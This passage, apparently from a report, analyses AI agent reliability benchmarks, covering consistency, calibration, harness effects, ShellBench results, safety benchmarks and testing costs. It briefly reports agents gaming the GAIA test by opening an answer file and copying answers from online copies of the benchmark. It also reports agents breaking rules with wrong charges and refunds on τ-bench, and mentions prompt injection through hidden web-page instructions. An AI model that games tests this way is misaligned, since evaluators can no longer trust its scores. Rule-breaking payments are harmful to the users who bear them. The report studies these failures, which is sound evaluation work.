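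Reliability lags behind accuracy by much less than the raw scores suggest, because the two are on different scales. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has a reliability of 0.69. The most accurate succeeds 80.0% of the time and has a reliability of 0.85. It therefore has 76% fewer failures than the least accurate agent, and its reliability is 52% closer to a perfect 1, so reliability still lags by this comparison.

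According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 was no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor, but its reliability there was 0.79 and GPT-5.2's was 0.72. The claim may refer to GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning effort, which the team also tested.

In late November 2026, the tracker still listed 15 agents. The newest were based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results don't cover GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

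### Whether high accuracy makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't rely on raising accuracy alone to make agents consistent and well calibrated. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always giving 100% confidence, but they say this holds only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks.

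The critic's point starts to apply to consistency a little earlier than that. With five runs per task, the lowest possible outcome consistency is 0.04 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.84 at 95% and 0.97 at 99%. The 0.84 in the invoice example is the worst score an agent with 95% accuracy could get. The company therefore learns much less from measuring that agent's consistency separately than it would with an agent at 60% accuracy.

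The other measures are still useful when accuracy is high. The most accurate agent on GAIA has the lowest AUROC of all 15, at 0.57, so its confidence hardly helps to find its mistakes. Four other agents have similar accuracy on GAIA, between 30.8% and 34.4%, but their ECE ranges from 0.19 to 0.40 and their robustness to rewording from 0.71 to 1.00. Even 100% accuracy on invoices from regular suppliers would leave accuracy on invoices from foreign ones unknown.

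### Two benchmarks and one harness each

The study used one harness for each benchmark, and another harness could give quite different results. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.78% in the Claude Code harness, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5*. The same model scored 33.33% in HAL Generalist Agent, the harness that the Princeton team used for GAIA, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Both figures measure accuracy on another benchmark, but a change of harness that shifts accuracy by 44 points could easily affect consistency and calibration too.

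The Princeton team also found faults in the GAIA harness. Agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and some went directly to websites hosting a copy of the benchmark. A missing software component made agents fail every task involving an Excel file. The team fixed these problems for the final version of the study.

The τ-bench results are imprecise because they cover only 26 tasks. If GPT-5.5 always solves some tasks and always fails the others, its accuracy of 79.5% has a standard error of about 8 points, and running each task more times won't reduce that error.

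None of the twelve measures traces how an error spreads. The study compares the actions in one run with those in another but, unlike the studies of failed runs, doesn't check whether a step relied on an earlier mistake. Each task is separate, so a wrong account number saved in one task, as in the version B example, couldn't misdirect a payment in a later one. Rabanser and colleagues leave to future research the errors that build up over long sessions or pass from one agent to another.

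The safety measures come closest to covering consequences. GPT-4o read the record of each run, looked for broken rules and rated how serious each violation was. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds, a concern for anyone who wants an agent to make payments. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of cases, and those cases had an average severity of 0.6, where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's average is slightly above medium.

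### Everyday tasks in messy workspaces

ShellBench, a newer benchmark from the OpenClaw Foundation, covers some of the models that the Princeton study lacks. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes its 100 tasks, which give agents short requests and a cluttered workspace of emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets, receipts and PDFs. The foundation tested 13 models in five harnesses, one of which it makes itself.

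GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks, 62.5%, at $1.01 per run. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 61.4% at $0.17 per run, about a sixth of the price. With 100 tasks, a gap of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance.

GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 75% to 49% when the foundation ran the tasks two more times. This most likely means that the agent completed 75% of the tasks at least once in three runs and 49% every time, which would leave 26% with mixed results. If it succeeded about half the time on those, its average would be 49% + 13%, or 62%, which fits the published score.

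If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success and the runs were independent, only 24% of tasks would succeed three times in a row. The actual figure is 49%, so the failures cluster in certain tasks. This is good for a company whose daily work resembles the tasks that succeeded all three times, but the company can't tell from the average score whether its work does.

Omitted information accounted for 51% of the failures. In 87% of those cases, or about 44% of all failures, the agent had found the information but left it out. This resembles the earlier finding that agents often have the evidence they need and don't use it. Searching more thoroughly wouldn't help in these cases, but comparing the final answer with the agent's notes might.

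### Robustness in safety benchmarks

Benchmarks for agent safety also seldom test whether results hold when conditions change. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, classified 40 such benchmarks published since 2023 and concluded that robustness remains "effectively unbenchmarked". Benchmarks do test attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page that an agent reads, but an agent that resists those may still behave differently when an ordinary user rewords a request.

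They also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. The result was 0.10, lower than the average of 0.25 for four random rankings. The benchmarks cover different risks, so a model may really be safer in one respect than in another. But a company can't take a high rank on one benchmark as a sign that an agent is safe in general.

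### What fuller testing costs

Few benchmarks measure consistency and robustness, partly because agents are expensive to run. The newsletter post *New Paper* reports that the Princeton team's first version took 500 benchmark runs. With 14 models and two benchmarks, that is about 18 runs per model on each benchmark, compared with one for an ordinary score.

The next table multiplies the cost of one run of a benchmark by 18. The GAIA prices come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* and are for older models. The ShellBench figures are based on the assumption that Rubio-Licht's prices are for one attempt at one task.

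| Model and benchmark | One run through | 18 runs through |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, GAIA | $11 | $200 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (high effort), GAIA | $1,474 | $26,500 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ShellBench | $17 | $306 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ShellBench | $101 | $1,818 |

The choice of model can affect the cost of testing more than the number of runs does. Running Opus 4.1 through GAIA once costs about seven times as much as running DeepSeek R1 through it 18 times. The two ShellBench models are closer in price, so testing GPT-6.1 Sol 18 times costs about three times as much as testing GPT-6 Astra once.

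A company can also repeat only part of its test. Suppose each attempt at an invoice costs 10 cents. One run through all 1,000 invoices costs $100, and 18 runs cost $1,800. If the company does the other 17 runs on a random sample of 200 invoices, the total is 1,000 + 17 × 200 = 4,400 attempts, which cost $440. The results for consistency and rewording will be less precise, but a large problem would still show up.

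Repeats shouldn't replace the full run, though, because new invoices improve the accuracy estimate more than repeated ones do. At 95% accuracy, one attempt at each of 1,000 invoices gives a standard error of 0.7 points. With five attempts at each of 200 invoices, the total is still 1,000 attempts, but the standard error can be as high as 1.5 points.

Repeated and reworded runs can use the same answer key because the correct ledger entries don't change. Recording the agent's confidence adds only a short reply to each run. But someone has to work out the correct entries before testing the agent on foreign invoices. At $5 of a clerk's time per invoice, entering by hand the 640 invoices needed for a precise catch rate would cost $3,200, and running the agent on them once would cost $64.
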